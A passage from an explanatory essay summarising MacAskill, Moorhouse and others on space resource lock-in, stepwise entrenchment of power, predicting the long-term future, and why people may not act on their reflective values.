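The first division of space might last, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it. Letting groups keep whatever they reach first would favour the most powerful group at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company could get far ahead of its rivals without fighting them, by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system that might supply a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches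 Earth.

Humanity as a whole could spend a million years thinking and lose only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. But a group that waits while its rivals launch probes could lose all of them. Unless everyone agrees to wait, even people who want a long period of reflection have a reason to launch before they finish it.

Lock-in could also begin before anyone had the means to make it permanent. MacAskill imagines a government that can stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. After ten such steps it would have lasted more than 10,000 years. But if each step had a 90% chance of success, the government would have only a 35% chance of completing all ten. With a 99% chance at each step, it would have a 90% chance overall. So the process is likely to work only if the government becomes very secure early on.

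MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, and he attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts his case that such events could have lasting effects, but says he gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether they will make the future better or worse. For example, someone might know that the first auction of star systems will have permanent effects but have no idea which rules to support. It seems easier to predict that holding the auction before most people had thought about it would be bad.

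Some permanence might be useful. Nardo's division has to last to satisfy anyone for long, and a lasting treaty against grabbing galaxies could protect the time people need to reflect. But its drafters would have to decide what to make permanent before they had done that reflecting themselves.

### Why people may not act on their reflective values

Even with unlimited time and a fair division, people might not do what their idealised selves would want. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Someone may want to help the poor or protect forests, and believe that this is best. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and be willing to give up her cause if she learned that something else mattered more. They think most people are much closer to the first description. People don't generally behave as though they were profoundly ignorant about morality and eager to learn.

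MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make reflection very easy. A person might be able to run billions of simulations of herself thinking for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. But many people may not want the results. They suspect that most people today would find the idea confusing, assume that their views wouldn't change, or think of their idealised self as an unpleasant alien. For example, an environmentalist might ask for advice on how to protect forests but refuse advice on whether to protect them.

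Her idealised self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would persuade her after a million years, with a much better brain, may not persuade her now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He would have to learn about computers, companies and private life as we know it before he could understand the problem.

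If Carlsmith is right that no idealisation has special authority, the environmentalist isn't necessarily making a mistake when she hears what her idealised self thinks and decides to keep her forests. But such choices mean that a study of idealised values could predict the future badly. Suppose most people would want galaxies after long reflection, but hardly any of them reflect for long or act on the result. They will sell their galaxies for better houses, and the few people who already want them will decide what happens to nearly all the galaxies.

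Good things might still happen without anyone aiming at them. Most people have only tried to make themselves and their families richer, yet the world is far richer than it was 300 years ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that value in general would increase in the same way. Two people who trade both become wealthier, but self-interest gives them no reason to create happy people who would do nothing for them, and it might give them a reason to create digital servants with miserable lives. People may also value something good only as a means to something else, and then they tend to stop pursuing it when they have enough. A man who buys books to become well read will own far fewer than a woman who wants as many books as she can get.
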